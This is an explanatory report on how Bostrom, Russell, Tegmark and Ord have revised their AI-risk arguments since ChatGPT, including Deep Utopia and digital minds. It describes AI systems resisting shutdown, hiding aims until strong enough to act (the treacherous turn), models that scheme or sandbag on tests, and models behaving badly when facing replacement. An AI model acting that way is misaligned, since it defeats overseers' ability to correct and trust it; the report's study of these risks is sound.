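# How Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark and Ord revised their views on AI risk after ChatGPT

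## What the four books claimed, and how AI has changed since

Between 2014 and 2020, four academics published books that brought the idea of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on extreme risks from technology, wrote *Life 3.0* (2017). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, wrote *Human Compatible* (2019). Toby Ord, a philosopher and colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), which covers AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

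All four men wrote their books before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and language models reached a mass public. A language model is an AI system that first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large amount of human writing. When the four were writing, the systems that represented progress in AI played board games and video games, and they learned quite differently. It is therefore an open question whether the books' arguments hold for language models, and whether the four still make them.

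Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in practically every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so the term also covers the risk that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

### Eight claims

The numbers below identify the claims from here on.

1. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal (*Superintelligence*).
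2. Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on (*Superintelligence*).
3. The treacherous turn: an AI system may behave well until it is strong enough not to (*Superintelligence*).
4. The intelligence explosion: AI systems that improve AI systems could bring about a rapid rise in ability (*Superintelligence*).
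5. Reducing existential risk is humanity's chief moral priority (*Superintelligence*).
6. Many different futures with advanced AI are possible, and people should decide which they want (*Life 3.0*).
7. The danger lies in machines that pursue fixed, wrongly specified objectives, and the remedy is machines that are uncertain about human preferences (*Human Compatible*).
8. The chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century is about 1 in 10 (*The Precipice*).

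Claims 1 and 2 are older than *Superintelligence*. They appear in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), an article that shares its title with the book's seventh chapter. Bostrom uses "intelligence" there for something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Such skill can serve almost any goal, so a system could plan brilliantly and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system cannot hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His argument is also compatible with the existence of moral truths. Even if any fully rational being who grasped them would act on them, a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

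Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it is hard to refute by pointing to any particular machine. The same article also makes a bolder claim about engineering, that a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. Experience with real systems can be evidence against the engineering claim without weakening claim 1, but critics and defenders of the book easily confuse the two.

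The argument for claim 2 concerns agents, meaning systems that choose a series of actions to bring about an outcome. An agent can help bring about a future outcome if it still exists at that time, so it has a reason to go on existing even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to protect its present goals, because a version of itself with other goals would work for something else. In the book, Bostrom adds that an agent has reason to seek greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources. He presents all of these as tendencies with exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to become a partner whom others can trust.

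If claim 3 is right, good behaviour in tests might prove little. Bostrom illustrates this with a story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book. Driverless trucks and military drones cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a closed environment. It cooperates better as they make it more capable, so they let it out, and it begins to remake the world to suit its own goals.

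An AI can also arrive there without being deceitful from the beginning. In another of Bostrom's cases, the AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time the best available method is to be useful and charming. Its goal stays the same, but it eventually becomes clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. This makes Claim 3 hard to test, because we would see a weak system behave well whether the claim were true or false.

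For claim 4, Bostrom describes a possible course of events, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, divides into four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. In the second, it does more of this work than the researchers do, and its ability rises sharply. In the third, it makes a long-term plan and pretends to be nice while it prepares. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline of the reasoning, treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and existential catastrophe as a plausible default outcome if one occurs.

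The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that the reading-group guide quotes, disputed the inference that greater intelligence brings power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to be to people what people are to mice. Davis asked what follows if it is instead what an elephant is to a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but does not control mice.

Claim 5 is an ethical claim, and it rests mainly on the size of the possible future. Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy humanity might one day reach could support at least 10^85 computational operations, the equivalent of 10^58 emulated human lives. If those lives matter as much as present ones, even a slight reduction in the chance of losing them outweighs nearly everything else. At the end of the book he calls reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular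 point of view. Someone who counts only the interests of people who already exist need not agree.

*Life 3.0* also warns of machines with the wrong goals, but much of it is about what people want. Tegmark (2017) opens with a story in which a secret team inside a company builds Prometheus, an AI that excels at one task, programming AI systems. When they launch it at nine on a Friday morning, it is slightly worse at that task than they are. By two in the afternoon its fifth version has far exceeded their benchmarks, and within three months its media business takes in over $100 million a day. The team is acting on the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Claim 4 therefore appears in Tegmark's book as well as Bostrom's. Prometheus learns from a stored copy of much of the web, much as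 today's language models do. The team remains unsure how its goals will develop.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve possible futures in Tegmark's fifth chapter. In "Libertarian Utopia", people and superintelligences live side by side under a system of property rights. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society by strict rules that most people approve of. In "Enslaved God", people confine a superintelligence and use what it produces for good or ill, and in "Conquerors", the AI gets rid of people. In two of the twelve, people deliberately stop short of superintelligence, but neither future is inviting. One is a surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research, and the other is a return to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish.

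Tegmark left the choice to his readers. The chapter ends by asking what they want, and the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) invited them to vote. Claim 6 is therefore looser than the others, and revising it would mean narrowing the options or telling readers which to choose.

Russell treats the problem as one of engineering. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective and make it increasingly good at achieving it. But people seldom write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. In one of his thought experiments, a robot removes the acid from the oceans in a way that asphyxiates humanity. His remedy has three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from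 what people do.

A machine that is uncertain of its objective can gain by letting its owner switch it off. Suppose it has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the owner, and only the owner knows which. If the machine goes ahead at once, the plan is worth +2 on average. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it defers to the owner, waiting with the off switch within the owner's reach, the result is +5 on average, because the owner will stop the bad plan and allow the good one. In general, if *u* is the unknown value of the plan, going ahead is worth the average of *u*, written E[*u*], and deferring is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than E[*u*] or zero. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring, and the advantage shrinks if the owner judges badly.

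Reviewers disputed the danger more than the remedy, and two of them in effect denied claim 1. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in the *New York Times* in 2019 that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, and that these would temper a machine's behavior. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in *Nature* that he struggled to find any intelligence in the ocean robot.

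Ord states the shared argument most compactly and puts a number on it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he repeats his book's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years: 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. "Unaligned" here means that the AI does not pursue what its makers or humanity intend. He calls the numbers best guesses and says he usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten, so his opinion would have to change a lot before claim 8 changed.

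The reasoning takes up thirteen pages of *The Precipice*, which a reader copied into the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. Ord starts from agents that learn by reward. Designers can write the rule for reward by hand or let the agent infer one from watching people, and he thinks neither method can yet capture human values. An agent maximising its reward would resist being switched off, since it gets no reward while off. For similar reasons it would resist changes to its reward, gather resources, and hide all this until people could no longer meaningfully resist. Ord calls this argument, which leads from claim 2 to claim 3, the most speculative case for a major risk in the book. He also reports that those who counselled caution in 2020 agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that matches or exceeds every aspect of human intelligence, was decades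 away. He says they typically asked for alignment research, not regulation.

Ord tied his conclusion to the "existing paradigm" in AI and hoped that researchers might switch to another in which the problems did not arise. They switched within three years, though the change may or may not have removed the problems.

### From game players to language models at work

Ord had in mind reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A game-playing system starts with more or less random moves, and training adjusts its network to make moves that led to a win or to points more likely. This cycle repeats a huge number of times. In 2015 researchers used this method to build a program that learned dozens of Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind created in 2017, went from novice to grandmaster at chess in four hours, and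 the same algorithm far surpassed the best human Go players within eight. Such systems are designed as agents that take a sequence of actions to reach an explicit objective against an opponent who tries to stop them. Their training teaches them nothing about human life beyond the game.

In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model receives a passage of text and gives a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a slightly higher probability to the word or fragment that actually came next. The procedure minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true continuation. The penalty for a single prediction is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Ord estimated that the text came to something like a trillion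 words, including all of Wikipedia and vast parts of the internet. This stage does not reward the model for affecting the world, and Ord remarked that the resulting systems are not inherently agents.

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. To make ChatGPT from such a model, OpenAI had people write good answers for it to imitate, then had people rank the answers it produced, and used reinforcement learning to push it towards the kind they preferred. Reinforcement learning was therefore still in use in 2022, but as a final step applied to a system already built by imitation.

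Developers later gave it a much larger part. They set a language model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early and well-known model trained this way. Nobody has to supply reasoning for the model to copy, so its skill no longer depends only on imitation.

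To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next instruction, until the job is done. Developers can then apply reinforcement learning to the whole sequence, rewarding success at the end. In this way the newest systems again resemble AlphaZero, except that they were already models of human writing before the rewards began.

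As of October 2026, the leading systems are language models trained in all these ways, and they do much of their work as agents. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system writes and runs programs, searches the web, operates other software, reads the error messages and tries again, on jobs that would take a skilled person hours. Developers run many copies at once on different parts of a task. AI companies use these systems to write much of their own code and to help with research on the next models, though people still set the priorities and often have to step in on longer jobs. Bostrom wrote on his website in August 2026 that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off".

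### New editions since 2022

Russell is the only one of the four known to have added new text to his book since ChatGPT appeared. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), the British reissue came out on 28 September 2023 with an afterword in which Russell discusses language models.

Bostrom's website, in the same August 2026 version, lists *Superintelligence* only as the Oxford University Press book of 2014. In the entry, he comments wryly that people could have used the intervening years to prepare but mostly spent them on the couch eating potato chips. The evidence for *Life 3.0* is thinner. The copyright page of the Penguin paperback dates the American and British hardbacks to 2017 and the paperback to 2018. There is no sign of a later edition with new text, but a copyright page cannot rule out a later printing elsewhere.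 Ord updated *The Precipice* in a talk, which he published on his website, and no revised edition of the book has come to light.

The only sources for three of the authors' later views are essays, talks, interviews and campaigns. These are shorter than a book, and somebody else often chose the question.

### Kept, amended, no longer made

This report sorts the eight claims into three classes. A claim is *kept* if its author restated it unchanged after November 2022. It is *amended* if the author restated it with different content, such as a new probability for claim 8 or the same probability over a shorter period. It is *no longer made* if the author expressly withdrew it, or if it is absent where one would expect it. Withdrawal is much stronger evidence than absence that an author has dropped a claim, so the report states which applies whenever it classes a claim as *no longer made*.

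Silence about a claim is weak evidence that an author has changed his mind. Interviewers may not have asked about it, or he may see no need to repeat an argument that is still in print. He may also be writing about only one part of the subject. Bostrom says on his website that many of his papers examine one aspect of a problem or follow out a particular set of assumptions, and he attributes misconceptions about his views to people who have read only portions of his work. Such a paper can leave out claim 5 without Bostrom having changed his mind about it. It can also contain a conclusion that he would not endorse after taking other considerations into account.

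An author's omission of an earlier claim matters when the claim would have been relevant. If an author who once gave a probability of catastrophe later writes at length about how likely catastrophe is without giving a figure, the omission is worth recording. It is still not a retraction, because the author hasn't said that the old claim was wrong or that he no longer holds it.

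## Bostrom's Deep Utopia and his interviews since 2022

Bostrom's first book after *Superintelligence*, *Deep Utopia* (2024), contains little about the danger of AI because he assumes that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and use it well. He asks what they would then do with their lives. The book is therefore weak evidence about how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. His interviews are better evidence, and in them he still calls the transition to superintelligence dangerous. Since late 2023 he has also warned that people might become so afraid of AI that they never build it.

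### When nobody needs human effort

In most earlier utopias, people still have problems but handle them better. Goods are scarce, but the government shares them fairly, and people fall ill, but everyone gets good free care. Bostrom calls these utopias shallow, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A richer version also does away with scarcity and paid work. Machines make everyone's job redundant, but people can still spend the day raising children, learning Greek or getting fit.

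Bostrom argues that many of these pastimes would lose their point too. People exercise partly to be fit and study partly to know things, but with sufficiently advanced technology, tiny machines could condition a person's body during sleep, and an AI could edit new skills into the brain. Arena's *A Solved World* describes a case in which even parenting could lose its point, because a child would do better with an AI nanny that is always responsive, and even flawed in the right ways, than with a parent. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental", meaning that human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. Hammerton's review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, says that Bostrom has moved from the existential threat of superintelligence to the existentialist one.

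In the world Bostrom imagines, people can also change their own emotions and desires, perhaps by taking a pill. Anyone who feels bored can get rid of the feeling. A person might then be perfectly content while doing nothing that matters, and Bostrom asks whether anything in such a life would be worth having.

Bostrom answers with a list of values that could survive, which he calls "five rings of defence". The first is pleasure. The second is the quality of experience. According to The Independent, he suggests that people with enhanced minds could appreciate natural beauty or quantum physics in ways nobody can now. The third is activity enjoyed for its own sake. The fourth is artificial purpose, which people create by setting themselves a goal. Nobody needs to climb Mount Everest, but climbers find meaning in it, and someone whose goal is to reach the summit on foot cannot delegate the climb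 to a machine.

The fifth ring, "sociocultural entanglement", covers purposes that come from other people. If a friend wants a present that you made yourself, only you can supply it. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a blog review, notes that much of the book concerns ways social life could provide enough purpose. This ring looks like the strongest of the five, because the need is real and comes from outside the person who meets it. But it depends on the friend continuing to want handmade presents. Bostrom has supposed that people can rewrite their wants, so the friend would need a reason to keep a desire that only another human can satisfy.

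The same reviewer complains that Bostrom has in mind people much like himself, left-leaning academics in rich Western countries, whose values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. Bostrom only briefly mentions some Eastern cultures that discourage any attachment to purpose, though the reviewer thinks they offer a better argument than his main ones. The writer Calum Chace doubts the book's premise. He argues that every problem people solved in the past revealed several new ones, so he expects the world to keep getting a bit better without ever running out of problems. One of the reviews in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a collection by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, faults the book for surveying possible answers and then stopping on page 427 without choosing one.

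*Deep Utopia* explores a hypothetical future rather than forecasting one, so Chace's objection is not a serious problem for it. The journalist Steven Levy raised a similar doubt in a spring 2026 interview with Bostrom, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*. Levy said that the United States is already very rich and still denies services to the poor, so he expected that AI's abundance would not reach everyone either. Bostrom replied that Levy might be right. He explained that the book assumes everything goes extremely well, including that governance is handled reasonably well, in order to ask what a good human life would look like under ideal conditions.

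Levy also asked what had changed to make Bostrom more optimistic. Bostrom did not describe any change. He called himself a "fretful optimist" and said that his excitement about what AI could do for human life was consistent with a real possibility of things going wrong. *Deep Utopia* takes up a different subject from *Superintelligence*, but he does not present it as a change of mind. His earlier work also shows this optimism. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, published six years before *Superintelligence*, argues that some ways of living beyond present human limits would be extremely worthwhile. On his website, Bostrom lists as common misconceptions about his work that he is "anti-AI" and that he is a gung-ho transhumanist. He is still concerned about the risk. On the same site, he jokes that people have spent the years since *Superintelligence* on the couch with potato chips,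 and adds that there is now some alarm but that it is unclear whether people can get into "match shape" in time.

### The fear that nobody will ever build it

UnHerd (2023) published an interview with Bostrom on 10 November 2023, four months before *Deep Utopia* came out. Britain had just held an international summit on AI, and the White House had issued an executive order on it. Bostrom was struck by how quickly a subject that most people had treated as science fiction had reached top-level policymakers. He put this down mainly to technical progress, since people had seen for themselves how much better each version of GPT was than the last.

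He then told UnHerd that he had begun to worry that concern about AI might go too far. AI could become so stigmatised that nobody dared say anything good about it, and governments might ban it permanently, an outcome he called a "permafrost". He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier. He also thought it would be very bad, because he believed every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence.

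Existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so this view implies that never building superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if people lived comfortably for a very long time. Anyone trying to minimise existential risk then has to count the risk of a permanent ban as well as the risk from AI. A reader who does not share Bostrom's view of what humanity could become has much less reason to count a ban as a catastrophe.

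Critics of AI safety seized on these remarks. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* took them as an admission that the warnings had gone too far. This misread Bostrom, who had also said that people were still not concerned enough. He wanted concern to rise a little further and then stop. The article's more interesting objection is that a backlash should not be rated less likely than a hostile AI, because the danger from superintelligence is purely theoretical, whereas fear has already held back nuclear energy. Nuclear energy does show that fear can restrict a useful technology for decades. But many countries kept building reactors, and permanently stopping AI development would require a ban that held everywhere.

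Bostrom's second argument against waiting too long concerns the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology, and AI last, humanity has to survive three dangers. If AI comes first and goes well, he expects it to deal with the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that each technology has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all three is then about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if AI comes last and 90 percent if it comes first.

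He conceded that the real situation is more complicated because people need time to prepare for AI, which can reverse the result. If AI would be 40 percent likely to kill everyone today but only 10 percent likely after long preparation, building AI first gives a 60 percent chance of survival, while waiting still gives 73 percent. The argument therefore depends on how much safer preparation would make AI, whether a superintelligence would remove the other dangers, and whether governments could slow down synthetic biology while they prepared. Bostrom said that the useful question is which technologies to speed up and which to slow down.

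None of this reasoning was new. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published eleven years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2003) considered whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. He compared the same two sequences, with nanotechnology as the rival danger, and concluded that the total risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. His worry about never developing it is nearly as old. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) treated a plateau as one of four broad possibilities for the species, alongside extinction, recurrent collapse and a posthuman future. By 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he was classing permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe.

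After ChatGPT, Bostrom changed his view of how stagnation might come about. He now thought specifically that a public backlash could cause it, and he considered this more likely than before. He told UnHerd that the worry had started in the previous year or so.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom briefly mentioned the backlash again in Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (February 2026). The interviewer asked for the strongest moral reason *not* to take the interests of advanced AI systems seriously. Bostrom thinks we should take them seriously, so he looked for the least weak reason not to. One candidate was that concern for digital minds might contribute to a backlash that slowed or halted AI.

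Another of his answers in that interview bears directly on claim 5, that reducing existential risk is humanity's chief moral priority. When the interviewer credited him with arguing that people undervalue future generations, Bostrom corrected him, saying he had argued only that reducing existential risk should come first if future people count as much as present ones. They do for total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, but Bostrom said he had not been arguing for such a theory. He had also qualified the claim in *Superintelligence*, but readers could easily think he held this impersonal view himself, and in 2026 he distanced himself somewhat from it.

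Bostrom also said that superintelligence is now close enough to concern people who are already alive. In his view, someone who gives priority to those people should plausibly want it sooner, while someone who gives equal weight to possible future people might prefer to wait somewhat longer.

Levy pressed him on this a few months later, after Bostrom had published a paper on when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom said he was irked by opponents of AI who accuse its builders of killing them and their children, and he mentioned the recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said it is even more probable that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", as everyone has for several hundred thousand years. Levy replied that there is a big difference, because in the book's scenario nobody is born afterwards.

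The two sentences do use "everyone dies" in different senses. Without AI, everyone now living will eventually die and others will take their place. If AI kills everyone, humanity ends. Bostrom accepted the distinction and said that he had obviously been very concerned about extinction, but that in this paper he was asking only what would be best for people who exist now. He thinks developing AI would raise their life expectancy, even if it is quite risky. He gave an estimate on *The a16z Show*, in an interview that IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* dates to 19 November 2026. He said that people could expect to live for 1,200 to 1,400 years if they stopped dying of old age, and he thought that might be a conservative estimate. The figure is an average over hypothetical lives, and no clinical evidence supports it.

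Bostrom sees a use for a pause in AI development, though all this could suggest that he wants companies to go as fast as they can. The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), a podcast episode with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, was advertised on 13 May with the line that Bostrom believes "we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation". But according to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2026, he said that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could make the outcome vastly safer. He doubted that companies or governments would slow down voluntarily, given the money at stake and the competition between the United States and China.

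Bostrom can favour a short pause at the end while fearing a permanent ban, because the two policies are very different. But in practice, a government strong enough to enforce a pause against commercial pressure may also be strong enough to extend it indefinitely, especially if the public is frightened. In his Gulan interview, Bostrom suggests a more modest way to ease the pressure, which is to have Chinese investors buy shares in American AI companies and American investors buy shares in Chinese ones. Each side would then gain something from the other's success and have less reason to take risks to win.

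### Timelines and surprises

Bostrom has long expected superintelligence in the first half of this century. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) set out the case for believing that it would arrive in the century's first third, which ends in about 2033. He has phrased his recent remarks more cautiously. He told UnHerd in November 2023 that no obvious barrier would prevent AI from reaching a level beyond human control within a year or two, though he did not call that the most likely outcome. In 2025 he told the interviewer Adam Ford that he still could not rule out a timeline of a year or two.

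His reason in 2023 was that progress can be sudden. Scaling from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had unlocked new abilities, and nobody knew what the next step would unlock. He also mentioned "grokking", in which a system at first improves slowly by memorising examples of a problem, then picks up the underlying principle and improves very quickly. If that can happen with general abilities, slow progress so far is weak evidence that progress will be slow next year. No superintelligence appeared in the two years after the UnHerd interview. That does not prove him wrong, since he had said only that it was possible, but it also means we can infer little from the remark about when he expected it.

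By September 2025, Bostrom sounded surer of where AI was heading. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) quotes him telling the *London Standard* that "it's all happening now" and that the world seems to be on track for AGI. He said he was quite impressed by the speed of progress over the past several years. In the Gulan interview, he predicted rapid developments.

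He also told Gulan that some of the problems he had predicted on theoretical grounds in *Superintelligence* have begun to appear. The most advanced models, he said, are starting to understand their own situation and to think strategically. They can work out that they might have reason to behave differently in tests than in actual use. Some can scheme, or "sandbag", which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

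This is most relevant to claim 3, the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop. To do this, the AI must be able to tell when people are watching and see a reason to act differently. In 2014 no system could do either. However, the AI must also have a lasting aim of its own that it wants to protect, and recognising a test does not show that a model has one. Bostrom was careful on this point, saying that the systems are *beginning* to present *some* of the challenges.

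In his last question, Gulan asked Bostrom which of his old beliefs he had become less sure of. Bostrom answered that he had been surprised by how long AI has stayed at roughly human level, able to hold a conversation in ordinary language. This period has turned out to last at least several years. In *Superintelligence* he had compared progress to a train that would probably rush straight through the station marked "human level". He was also surprised by how human-like the systems are.

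This is the clearest correction to the book in any of these interviews, but it concerns only the years before any intelligence explosion. Bostrom still thinks an intelligence explosion is possible, and he advised smaller countries to acquire assets that would be valuable if one happened. If the period before it is longer than he thought, researchers can study systems of roughly human ability, and talk to them, before anyone builds something much stronger. In 2014 he had not expected them to have that chance.

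## Bostrom on digital minds and the cosmic host

*Superintelligence* is mostly about what an AI might do to people, but in it Bostrom also worried about "mind crime", the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer. A superintelligence that wanted to understand human psychology might run very detailed simulations of people. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, it could make huge numbers of them suffer and then delete them without anyone outside the computer noticing.

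Bostrom wrote two papers with Carl Shulman, then a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, about how people could live alongside digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and whose interests matter for their own sake. This work dates back to 2020, so ChatGPT did not prompt it. In a later paper of his own, Bostrom asks whether the AI we build should also respect the wishes of beings elsewhere in the cosmos.

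### Minds that gain more than people do

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from an old objection to utilitarianism by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain so much more from every resource than people do that a utilitarian would have to give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could one day build such beings, which they call "super-beneficiaries" because "monster" is insulting. They also discuss "super-patients", whose interests would count for more than people's because they had a higher moral status. That idea is more controversial, so most of their argument assumes only that some digital minds would matter as much as people do.

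Copying and speed are enough to cause trouble. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A digital mind's living costs would then be 1/120 of a person's. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, a public fund pays each person exactly what a person needs to live. One digital mind moves in with an equal right to the payments, and it and its copies double in number every month. After a year there are 4,096 of them. The fund has not grown, so each resident now receives about a fifth of what a person needs, which is too little for the people to live on but more than 23 times what a digital mind needs. With one vote per resident, the digital minds also have 80 percent of the votes.

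The digital minds have a reason to keep money they don't need to live on, because they can spend it on faster hardware. Shulman and Bostrom think such minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people, and that at lower speeds the cost would rise roughly in proportion to the speed. A mind with 23 times its basic living costs could therefore live through about 23 years of experience in one calendar year, which no person can buy. The people will starve unless the town takes the money back, but doing so would deprive each digital mind of decades of life.

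*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates individual and collective claims. A super-beneficiary is an individual that gets more out of resources than any person can, whereas copying only produces more individuals. The objection is right about the definition, but the town in the example still has to decide whom to feed. Copying explains why the digital minds outweigh the people as a group, and speed explains why each digital mind can use so much.

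Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to super-beneficiaries, and different theories of well-being favour different routes. If well-being is pleasure, designers could give a digital mind pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution probably made our pains stronger than our pleasures, because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of having offspring, while no single meal can gain it as much. If well-being is getting what one wants, designers could build a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. A critic who rejects one of these theories still has to deal with the others. However, Shulman and Bostrom assume, without arguing for it, that a suitably built AI could be conscious, so someone who thinks that only living things can be conscious can reject most of their case.

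Their solution depends on how much wealth digital minds could create. They compare three options: giving everything to people, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and people 0.01 percent. For a total utilitarian, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as the best one. They think that from an ordinary human point of view it may also be over 90 percent as good as people having everything, because 0.01 percent of an astronomically larger economy would still make everybody rich. The 90 percent figure is a guess that seems reasonable for people who mainly want long, comfortable lives, but much too high for people who care about who runs the world.

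A digital majority could also cancel the bargain later. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating minds that want to uphold it, but ask whether this would be wrong, since many people would object to engineering children's desires in the same way. They reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default. To defend limits on copying, they imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They argue that governments would surely restrict this and could fairly apply similar rules to digital minds.

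### Proposals, and what one company has done

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, turn these ideas into a long list of tentative claims, which they first drafted in 2020. They repeat the 99.99 percent compromise and add practical proposals, including these:

- AI developers should store enough information about their most advanced systems to reconstruct them later, in case future generations want to revive them and give them better lives. Spending about 0.1 percent of the cost of running the AI on storage might be reasonable.
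- The largest AI organisations should each make somebody responsible for representing the interests of digital minds, even if it is only part of that person's job at first.
- Somebody should run a pilot project that changes a real system out of concern for its welfare, even on shaky philosophical grounds, to set a precedent.
- Nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. Consent alone is not enough protection, because a developer could design a mind to agree to anything and then copy it.
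- Governments should regulate the mass production of minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote.

Bostrom and Shulman also keep the 2014 worry about mind crime, in which an AI creates and abuses other minds within its own thoughts. They conclude that regulators may have to monitor an AI's thoughts if this is possible. To protect privacy, they suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of everything else.

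On LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if one could adapt a declaration of human rights to beings that do not fit its basic categories. One person, one vote, for example, makes little sense for a being that can become 4,096 beings in a year. Bostrom and Shulman do say that rights would need adapting, but they mostly start with a human institution and ask how to repair it. A reply under the post, apparently from one of the two men, describes the list as the "wreckage of an abandoned book project".

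At least one AI company, Anthropic, has since adopted something close to the storage proposal. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. The commitment was still on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page in August 2026.

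Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights covers less than Bostrom and Shulman wanted. A company runs many copies of a model at once, each with its own conversation, and they would prefer it to save the full state of every copy when that copy stops running. If that costs too much, they want it to save everything needed to recreate the state, including what users typed. Weights preserve the model but not the separate histories of its copies. If each copy were a subject with interests of its own, most of what it had been would still be lost.

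Anthropic doesn't credit the paper, and welfare is only one of its reasons, the one it calls most speculative. It also wants to help researchers and users who value old models. In fictional test scenarios, some of its models behaved badly when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hopes gentler retirements will reduce that risk.

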